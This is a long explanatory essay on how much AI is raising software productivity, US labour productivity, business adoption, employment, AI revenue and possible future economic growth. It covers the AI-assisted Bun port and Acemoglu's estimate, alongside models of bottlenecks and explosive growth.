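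Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. At first none of it worked. By Sumner's count, agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. They kept correcting the code until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

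If Sumner's estimate is right, the port went about 33 times faster by the calendar. But Anthropic didn't ship the new version in its own product, Claude Code, until 17 June, 34 days after the merge. If a version written by hand had needed the same 34 days, the whole job would have taken 399 days instead of 45, so AI made it about nine times faster, which is still a large gain. Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that the new version was in use. Sumner reported that it had 19 new faults, all since fixed, and that 128 old bugs were gone. On 8 July the new version was still available to the general public only as a preview.

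Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to make the project look good. The job was also unusually favourable. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the tests could check the result in either language, and Bun already had users. One person could also approve a change of a million lines, which few companies would allow. Building a new product has none of these advantages, but companies have many old programs they would like to move to newer languages, and those with thorough tests could benefit in the same way.

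### Why people misjudge their own speed

Before the 2025 trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent, although they had taken 19 percent longer with AI. One possible reason is that people notice effort more than time. Some found working with AI less tiring, so a slow task may have felt quick. In a survey of 2,898 engineers, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86 percent were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, while around 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour.

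People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which programmers built a small, self-contained program. They estimated that Copilot had made them about 35 percent more productive, but they had finished 56 percent faster. Subtracting a standard amount from self-reports therefore won't correct them.

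An accurate report of a speed-up can overstate the benefit of AI, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends four hours with an AI agent making an interactive chart that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up. But without AI she would have skipped the chart and spent the four hours on something else, so the gain is the value of the chart minus the value of that other work.

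METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. By Amdahl's law, a person can do a whole job three times as fast only if AI speeds up at least two-thirds of it. That is plausible for someone who writes code all day, but much less plausible for someone who spends half the week in meetings.

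The value estimates may be too high as well. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the errors in the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The same doubts apply to Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-ups.

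Studies that use different measures therefore report very different headline results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of claims about AI-assisted programming, found that the highest figures, from users and vendors, were roughly 70 percentage points above the lowest, from independent measurement. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found mostly positive results in the research, but warned that their apparent strength depends partly on how researchers define and report productivity.

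### Newer models and reorganised work

People who expect much larger gains can reply that these studies tested old models in companies that had not yet adapted to them. This is a good answer to the 2025 trial, because the programmers who returned for the follow-up went from 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster, and the second figure is probably too low. The slowdown is therefore not good evidence about the models of late 2026.

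This answer is weaker against Demirer and colleagues, who compared several generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent and releases by 10 percent. With both kinds of agents added, commits rose 180 percent and releases 30 percent. Better tools produced more finished software, but the increase in releases fell from about a quarter of the increase in commits to a sixth. If that pattern continued, AI would have to improve coding enormously to double releases.

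The company that He and colleagues studied is a better test of reorganised work, because it moved much of its reviewing to AI. Its developers' gains were still growing after nine months, perhaps because they were learning to use the tools or because the tools were improving. He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps in output when new models came out, but output jumped as much at a made-up release date in August 2025 as at the real ones.

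Their data end in April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so nobody yet has comparable field evidence on those models. The Bun port used an early version of Fable 5, but it is a single success that Anthropic had good reason to publicise. Still, it suggests that AI can take over much of the reviewing where good tests exist, which would raise the share of the job that AI speeds up. Companies could find out how much this matters by counting the features their customers use before and after they let AI approve routine changes. If that number barely rises even when code no longer waits for a human reviewer, the remaining bottleneck is probably deciding what to build or finding people who want it.

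## What do productivity, business and employment statistics show?

If AI helps programmers write code more than it helps them produce finished software, the gain for the whole economy should be smaller still, because most people don't write software and many firms don't use AI. US statistics fit that expectation so far. Output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the previous two decades, but most of the extra growth comes from investment and from busier workers and machines. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

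### Labour productivity and TFP

US labour productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, which is how much it would grow if that quarter's pace lasted a year. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that economists had expected 2.8 percent. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and statisticians revise them, as they did when they raised the second-quarter rate from 1.4 percent to 2.1. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

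The San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes a measure that tracks technological progress more closely. It starts with total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment. It then removes changes in utilization, meaning how hard people work and how many hours machines run. A restaurant that serves twice as many customers with the same cooks and ovens has higher TFP, but if the cooks are simply busier, its technology hasn't improved. The adjustment is an estimate because nobody observes effort directly.

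Some press reports misused this measure. Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, compared labour productivity growth of 1.8 percent at the end of 2025 with an adjusted 0.2 percent, and called both labour productivity. The 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Growth over the whole year was 2.5 percent, according to the official release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The San Francisco Fed adjusts TFP, not labour productivity, so its figure also leaves out the benefit of new equipment. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew at an annual rate of 1.0 percent in that quarter before the adjustment and 0.3 percent after it. Busier workers and machines therefore explain about 0.7 percentage points of growth, much less than the 1.6 points that Delo's comparison suggests.

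The adjusted measure has since become worse. Averaging the Fed's quarterly figures for the year to mid-2026 gives this breakdown for the business sector:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked, and changes in workers' skills | 0.9 |
| Busier workers and machines | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Total labour productivity growth | 2.0 |

The fall in adjusted TFP probably does not mean that American technology got worse, because one year of this series is noisy. The Fed also published these figures before statisticians raised their estimate for the second quarter, but even if the whole revision went into adjusted TFP, the yearly figure would rise only about 0.2 points and stay slightly negative.

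A longer period is more reliable. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares average yearly growth in three periods:

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since the middle period, but TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that, and even those 0.2 points may not be due to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread. Li also found that of the four industries that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services has contributed more to productivity growth than it did before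 the pandemic.

Part of the pickup could also be a counting error, because productivity looks too high if statisticians miss some of the hours people work. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* points out that the state records used to correct the official job count omit unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the count misses an extra 0.5 percent of hours, productivity appears to rise by about 0.5 percent.

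### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because GDP includes investment. In the standard accounts,

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion, even if nobody ever uses the servers. The company doesn't add to GDP again the next year unless it builds another data centre or customers buy something that the first one produces.

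These sums are now large enough to affect national figures. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase equals about 1 percent of US GDP. The effect of AI spending on GDP is smaller because much of the equipment is imported, some of the data centres are in other countries, and not all the spending is for AI.

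The construction boom can also raise labour productivity temporarily. Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson said in November that data-centre spending was "putting upward pressure on resource utilization and the general price level", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Greater utilization accounts for the largest part of the year's productivity growth above. If AI investment caused some of that increase in utilization, it raised output per hour by keeping electricians and chip suppliers busy, and the gain will fade when construction slows.

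Carollo and colleagues report that prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips have risen enough to push up overall inflation. *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that smartphone prices rose in October at their fastest pace on record. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, is more optimistic than many of his colleagues. He calls AI "SI", for superintelligence, and expects it to speed up the production of ideas enough to keep growth well above its long-run average. If he's right, total factor productivity should show the gain, but there is little sign of this yet.

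The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the agency that compiles US GDP, estimated AI's contribution from industry data. In their main model, AI was associated with higher productivity, but the evidence weakened when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### Many firms use AI, but few use it deeply

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to July 2026, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis notes in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about 2031. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start, so the date could be earlier.

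Surveys of executives give higher figures. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that more than half of the firms had already invested in AI, although many smaller ones were only starting. The Census figure gives a corner shop and a bank equal weight, so it understates the share of people whose employers use AI. Some workers also use AI without telling their managers. But a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees use a chatbot to write emails.

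Most firms still make only limited use of AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a February 2026 speech that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and that some had given up. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent.

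That flat figure is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. A firm whose earnings gain grew from 1 percent to 10 percent would count the same in both years. Competition can also lead firms to pass the benefit to customers. If AI saves every accounting firm $100,000 a year and each firm cuts its clients' bills by the same total, profits stay the same although productivity has risen. But a benefit that spread from firm to firm should have raised the share of firms with an earnings gain, at least for a while, because the first firms to cut their costs keep the savings until their rivals catch up.

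The executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Work* perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' accounts showed. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute the gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that firms have done the work but have not yet sold the results. Executives could also be overestimating the gains, like the programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

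### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI has not caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in July, about where it had been since late 2024, and The Tribune reports that layoffs changed little in September. The best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. In an August update of their "Canaries" research, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

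AI is a plausible cause, because it is good at the well-defined tasks that firms give to beginners, such as fixing small bugs or summarising documents. But a general shortage of vacancies could produce a similar pattern. US employers added an average of only 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July, and when firms stop hiring without laying anyone off, the harm falls on people who don't have a job yet. Software companies also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back after interest rates rose. Since software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, those cuts can look like the effect of automation.

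Reviewers of the evidence disagree about how to weigh these explanations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, concludes that AI probably has a small effect on total employment but may explain part of new graduates' difficulties. Brookings considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. A good test would compare firms in the same industry that faced the same interest rates but adopted AI at different times. If junior hiring fell first at the early adopters, and only in jobs that AI can do, the hiring slump would be a poor explanation for the decline.

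Workers' share of US output also fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing people, but it had already fallen a long way before ChatGPT existed.

Even if AI caused the whole gap for young workers, that would not amount to a large productivity gain. Beginners are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that replaces a junior analyst with an AI agent that does the same work saves one fairly low salary.

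### Has AI revenue levelled off?

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd warns that Anthropic's growth might slow once it has no more customers to win from OpenAI.

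Robin Hanson's claim that AI revenue has levelled off is therefore wrong for the first half of 2026. The evidence since July is less clear. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Todd compared about the same figure with *AI 2027*'s forecast for September. Either Anthropic's growth paused over the summer or no newer figure was available. OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that it was near $70 billion. A rise of about 75 percent in seven weeks is so large that the two figures may have been calculated differently.

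If the Axios report is correct, the two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from about $100 billion in July to $135 billion two months later, and Hanson is still wrong. Without that report, the public figures can't rule out a recent slowdown. These figures are also run rates, which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by 12, so one unusually good month can exaggerate a year's sales. Audited revenue for a full year would be a better test.

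High revenue is compatible with a small effect on productivity. The combined revenue rate of $135 billion equals about 0.4 percent of US GDP, and some of the customers are abroad. When a law firm pays for an AI system, national productivity rises only if the firm produces more with its staff and equipment. Some buyers are still experimenting and may cancel.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

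Earlier technologies also spread for years before productivity growth rose. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as HB Wealth (2026) recounts. Productivity growth picked up about nine years later and stayed high until 2004. Factory owners likewise gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

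Computers and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that firms can use them in many kinds of production and that they lead to further inventions. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he proposed the productivity J-curve to explain why such technologies seem disappointing at first. Firms have to retrain staff, clean up records and redesign procedures before they benefit from the technology. This work creates value, but most of that value is never recorded as investment in the accounts.

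For example, a firm might have 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. In the first year, ten of them stop serving customers and reorganise the work around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million, so productivity appears to drop 10 percent, although those ten people have built an asset worth perhaps $1 million. The next year they return to their usual jobs and everyone produces 5 percent more than before the reorganisation. Output rises to $10.5 million, and measured productivity rises nearly 17 percent. The true gain is 5 percent, so the statistics exaggerate both the dip and the recovery.

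The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the United States has entered a long period of high productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, it puts the probability at 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity (TFP). The paper sees a resemblance to the 1990s. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in 1996, and with data only up to 1997, the model's estimate was still uncertain, even though a boom had already begun.

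This comparison shows that weak TFP is compatible with the start of a boom, but not that a boom is likely. An investment surge that never led to a boom would also raise labour productivity faster than TFP. People remember computers and electricity partly because the gains eventually came, and are less likely to remember technologies that kept disappointing. TFP has weakened since the end of 2025, so the same model would probably now give a figure below 21 percent.

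The J-curve could also conceal a large gain only if firms were making a great deal of hidden investment. To hide one percentage point of growth in a single year, American firms would have to increase their unmeasured investment by about 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion. They would have to add as much again in each further year that the gap lasted. $300 billion is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together collect from customers worldwide. Staff time is expensive enough to make such a sum possible, but it's hard to reconcile with surveys in which most firms are still running pilots. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, suggests that firms may be learning new tools instead of rethinking their businesses. If so, most of the reorganisation and the accompanying dip in measured productivity is still to come.

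### What GDP misses

GDP can also miss benefits that people already have, such as free help from a chatbot that replaces a paid service. If 100 million Americans each got $50 of such help a month, it would be worth $60 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. Free help to businesses is less of a problem, because they still sell what they produce with it at a price.

Cheaper services cause a more serious error. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour used to spend ten hours on a contract and now, with AI, spends five. The client pays $1,500 instead of $3,000. A statistician who tracks the price of a contract will find that the price has halved, output is unchanged and productivity has doubled. One who tracks the lawyer's hourly rate will see no change in price, conclude that the lawyer produced half as much in half the time, and record no productivity gain.

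RAND lists services, quality improvements and the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve among the hardest things to measure. Quality improvements matter a lot for AI. If a company puts a much better model behind a $20 subscription without raising the price, measured real output rises only if statisticians adjust for the improvement. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. To the extent that this explains the increase, customers are paying for a better product, and counting the increase as inflation understates output.

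These errors existed long before AI, so they can explain weak productivity growth now only if they have become worse. To hide one percentage point of growth, they would have to increase by another $300 billion every year.

### How to tell a lag from a small effect

National averages can't yet show whether AI's effect on productivity is delayed or just small, because TFP growth would be weak in 2026 either way. Data on individual firms could help distinguish the two. If there is a lag, firms that reorganised around AI in 2024 should now be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not, and those that reorganised in 2026 should fall behind at first and then catch up. If the effect is small, the early group should look much like the rest even after several years. Researchers would have to compare firms that were growing equally fast before they reorganised, because well-run firms tend to adopt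 new technology first.

The industry figures can be used for a cruder version of this test. If the lag explanation is right, information, finance and education should join professional services in contributing more to growth over the next few years. If productivity instead rises mainly in construction and chip supply, investment is the better explanation.

AI revenue also gives a rough idea of how long the lag explanation can remain plausible. Suppose Americans account for half of the $135 billion and get $3 of extra output for every dollar they spend. AI would then have raised US output by about 0.7 percent. Spread over three years, that is a little over 0.2 points of growth a year, which revisions and changes in utilization could easily hide. If revenue grew fourfold in another year and the return stayed the same, the gain would reach about 2.6 percent of GDP. Statisticians would find it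 hard to miss a rise of nearly two points in a single year. If revenue did grow that fast and adjusted TFP growth stayed near zero for several years afterward, either customers would be getting much less than $3 for each dollar or they would be spending enormous sums on reorganization that had not yet raised output.

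## How fast could AI make the economy grow?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), that difference amounts to nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Weak productivity growth so far doesn't disprove the high forecasts, because they depend on AI doing far more work than it does now. Economists on both sides use closely related models, and much of the gap comes from the different numbers they put into them.

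### Acemoglu's estimate

The simplest model uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, when a task gets cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the task's share of total spending times the percentage fall in its cost. If payroll work accounts for 1 percent of spending and new software cuts its cost by a fifth, productivity rises by about 0.2 percent, because that share of the economy's resources is freed for other uses. In this model, the software's abilities matter only through their effect on cost.

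In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by an average of 14.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

That is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Sloan reports that he expected GDP to rise by about 1 percent over the decade.

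Acemoglu explained the inputs in an op-ed, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. He based the cost saving on studies of ChatGPT on simple writing tasks and of an AI assistant in customer service, which together suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 percent. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The 4.6 percent figure covers only tasks that AI can do profitably within the decade.

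Both studies tested early chatbots on fairly easy work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, uses newer inputs. It multiplies labour's share of income (60 percent) by the share of people's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that AI actually does or helps with, and the gain on each task. It measures the gain in logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that a task costs 36 percent less.

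| | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those done with AI | Gain per task (log) | Rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.25% to 0.38% |
| 2030, modest scenario | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial scenario | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| 2030, extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

The first row suggests that AI had already delivered about half of Acemoglu's ten-year gain by the middle of this year, though its inputs are rough and a gain that small would not show up in the national statistics. The second row nearly matches his estimate, with AI doing 4 percent of tasks instead of 4.6 and cutting labour costs by 26 percent instead of 27. For Acemoglu to be right, AI would have to spread no further than about the level in Anthropic's mildest scenario for 2030 and then more or less stop until 2034, which seems unlikely.

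Other economists have estimated larger gains, even from older models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, based on the tasks GPT-4 could do. That is roughly eight to 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

Hulten's theorem measures the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it leaves out the value of something new, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It is also accurate only for small changes, because people spend a smaller share of their income on most things that become very cheap.

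### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose a country spends half its income on software and half on nursing, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so cheap software only partly makes up for scarce nursing. AI then makes software ten times cheaper. As people move from software into nursing, total output rises to 2.3 times its original level, and software's share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent. If software becomes ten times cheaper again, output rises by only another 43 percent. Even if software were free, output could not exceed four times its original level.

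Nursing becomes more expensive relative to software even though nurses work just as they did before, because hospitals have to pay them enough to keep them from taking other jobs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As a result, the part of the economy that improves fastest tends to shrink as a share of spending, and the part that improves slowly increasingly determines overall growth. Jones gives computers as an example in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People with desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

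A short formula gives the ceiling. If tasks with a share *s* of spending become free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *e*, which must be below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e)).

With *e* = 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If 30 percent of spending goes on tasks that become free, 30 of every 100 workers can move to the other tasks, and output rises by a factor of 100/70, or 1.43. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. With *e* = 0.5, people can also use more of the free tasks in place of the others, and output rises by a factor of 2.04.

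| Spending on tasks that become free | Output if *e* = 0 | Output if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times (3.6% a year) | 2.04 times (7.4% a year) |
| 37% (all cognitive work) | 1.6 times (4.8%) | 2.6 times (9.8%) |
| 50% | 2 times (7.2%) | 4 times (14.9%) |
| 80% | 5 times (17.5%) | 25 times (38%) |

The yearly rates average the rise over ten years and are in addition to ordinary growth of about 2 percent. The second row uses Korinek and colleagues' figures for the United States, where management, professional, sales and office jobs account for 62 percent of employment and labour earns 60 percent of income. If AI took over all this work within ten years, at no cost, growth would average roughly 7 to 12 percent a year. Double-digit growth is therefore possible without robots, but only under very generous assumptions.

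One of those assumptions is that everyone whose job disappears finds another. If *e* = 0 and none of them moves to another task, output doesn't rise at all, because the remaining tasks have no more workers than before. With *e* = 0.5 and 30 percent of tasks free, output rises to 1.43 times its original level instead of 2.04 times. Unemployment would therefore hold back growth as well as hurt the people who lost their jobs. But the formula leaves out new investment, which could raise output further.

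Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a model of this type to study growth in key American industries. According to a Princeton summary (2026), they attribute around half of past growth to automation. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gain from automating a task builds up slowly. After 20 years at that pace, the machine's productivity relative to a person's has risen by about 80 percent.

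Projections by economists who emphasise bottlenecks vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites one in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But if these economists assume fast enough improvement, their own model can produce double-digit growth. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

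A blogger who discusses that scenario in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30 percent by then. He thinks automation will come sooner than Jones imagines and that AI will be more general. He also points out that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, which is a weakness over several decades. When cars replaced horses, nobody had to automate grooming, because transport no longer needed it. The assumption is more reasonable over ten years, since laws, buildings and habits change slowly.

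The elasticity matters even more, and economists don't know it well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above 1, while Jones and Tonetti assume less than 0.5. Suppose tasks that account for 30 percent of spending become free. Output would rise to 1.6 times its original level if the elasticity were 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues found between stages of software work. It would rise to six times its original level at an elasticity of 0.8, and without limit at 1 or above.

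### If machines could do every task

Bottlenecks limit growth permanently only if some necessary task always needs people. At present, doubling the country's machines and buildings without adding workers would raise output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32, with capital earning 40 percent of income). If machines could do every task, doubling them would double output. People could then keep investing part of the extra output in more machines without running short of workers.

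How fast this would go depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves. With full automation and a fixed level of technology, the growth rate is

g = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital) − depreciation.

In Korinek and colleagues' figures, the economy produces about 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and capital loses 5 percent of its value each year. At those rates, an economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow only 2.1 percent a year, even if every job were automated. If a dollar of machinery produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20 percent. But computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings, and if capital lost 20 percent of its value each year, growth would fall to 5 percent. Full automation would therefore produce explosive growth only if the machines were also cheap and durable, or if technology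 kept improving.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect much of the growth to come from improving technology. New ideas are unusual because everyone can use them at the same time. Doubling a country's workers and machines would double its output even without new ideas. More workers also find more ideas, so output should more than double. Unlike the human population, the AI workforce could expand quickly as the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a large one-time rise in output if automation happens over a short period. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's.

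Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that if AI workers are cheap, people will spend much of any extra income on more of them, and the effective workforce could grow by more than 10 percent a year. This requires that running an AI worker takes about as much computation as a human brain performs, and nobody knows whether it does.

Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), gives numbers from a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh. If AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, output doubles every four years. Wages stay high while workers are scarce. Once automation passes a threshold, people compete directly with machines, so wages collapse, by about 85 percent in the 20-year case.

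Growth could become very fast before machines do everything. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates growth above 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Most of the difference between this and the 7.4 percent in the table above is timing. The simulation's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, at which making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.5 times. That is 9.5 percent a year over ten years, or just under 20 percent a year over five. The comparison is rough because the simulation also includes new investment, but it shows that people who agree about the bottlenecks can still disagree about growth if they expect automation at different speeds.

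Theory doesn't rule out explosive growth, as Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* concluded some years ago. But not all supporters of the idea expect it soon. According to a review by Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu later put the chance at roughly 50 percent by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### The five assumptions

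Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows this, and say that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. But they list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years, and they consider 4 or 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy. Most firms still use AI lightly, and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The best reply is that AI spreads more easily than motors did, because a firm can buy it online and needs no new building. Epoch AI's simulation also suggests that automating 30 percent of tasks would be enough. But AI would have to take over those tasks within a few years, and many workplaces are slow to change how people work, however quickly they can get the software.

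Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", much as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved off farms. If half of spending went on things whose output grew at 2 percent a year, the output of everything else would have to grow at 18 percent for the economy to grow at 10 percent. If those slow-growing things made up 80 percent of spending, the rest would have to grow at 42 percent.

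Technologists could answer that people will pay only so much for human service. Someone who would pay $5 extra for coffee served by a person may not pay $50, and a richer public would also have new automated products to buy, such as treatments that slow ageing. This argument works well for coffee but less well for land near a city centre, which AI can't produce.

The third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. All income from production goes to someone, which answers the objection that nobody will have the money to buy what AI makes if it replaces workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn 0.5 percent more than they would without AI, and owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Total demand need not collapse if the owners spend or invest their gains, or if governments tax and redistribute them.

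Investment is a harder problem because companies have to spend the money before the income arrives. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capital spending. Companies are willing to bet on AI, but one year of weak demand could frighten lenders and delay everything else. Korinek and colleagues leave out such swings in demand.

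Moll and Imas also assume that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Direct damage would have to reach about $3 trillion a year to offset 10 points of growth. Amodei warned of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and each $300 billion is around 1 percent of GDP. Fear of attacks is a more plausible obstacle to growth. If an attack shut down payments for a week, banks and governments might keep AI agents out of important systems for years, and the assumption of fast automation would fail too.

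Finally, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect on technology by 2030. In their model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so an economy that is 5 percent larger does 5 percent more research, and TFP growth rises from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out the possibility that AI research might produce AI that automates more research, which is the strongest reply to Moll and Imas.

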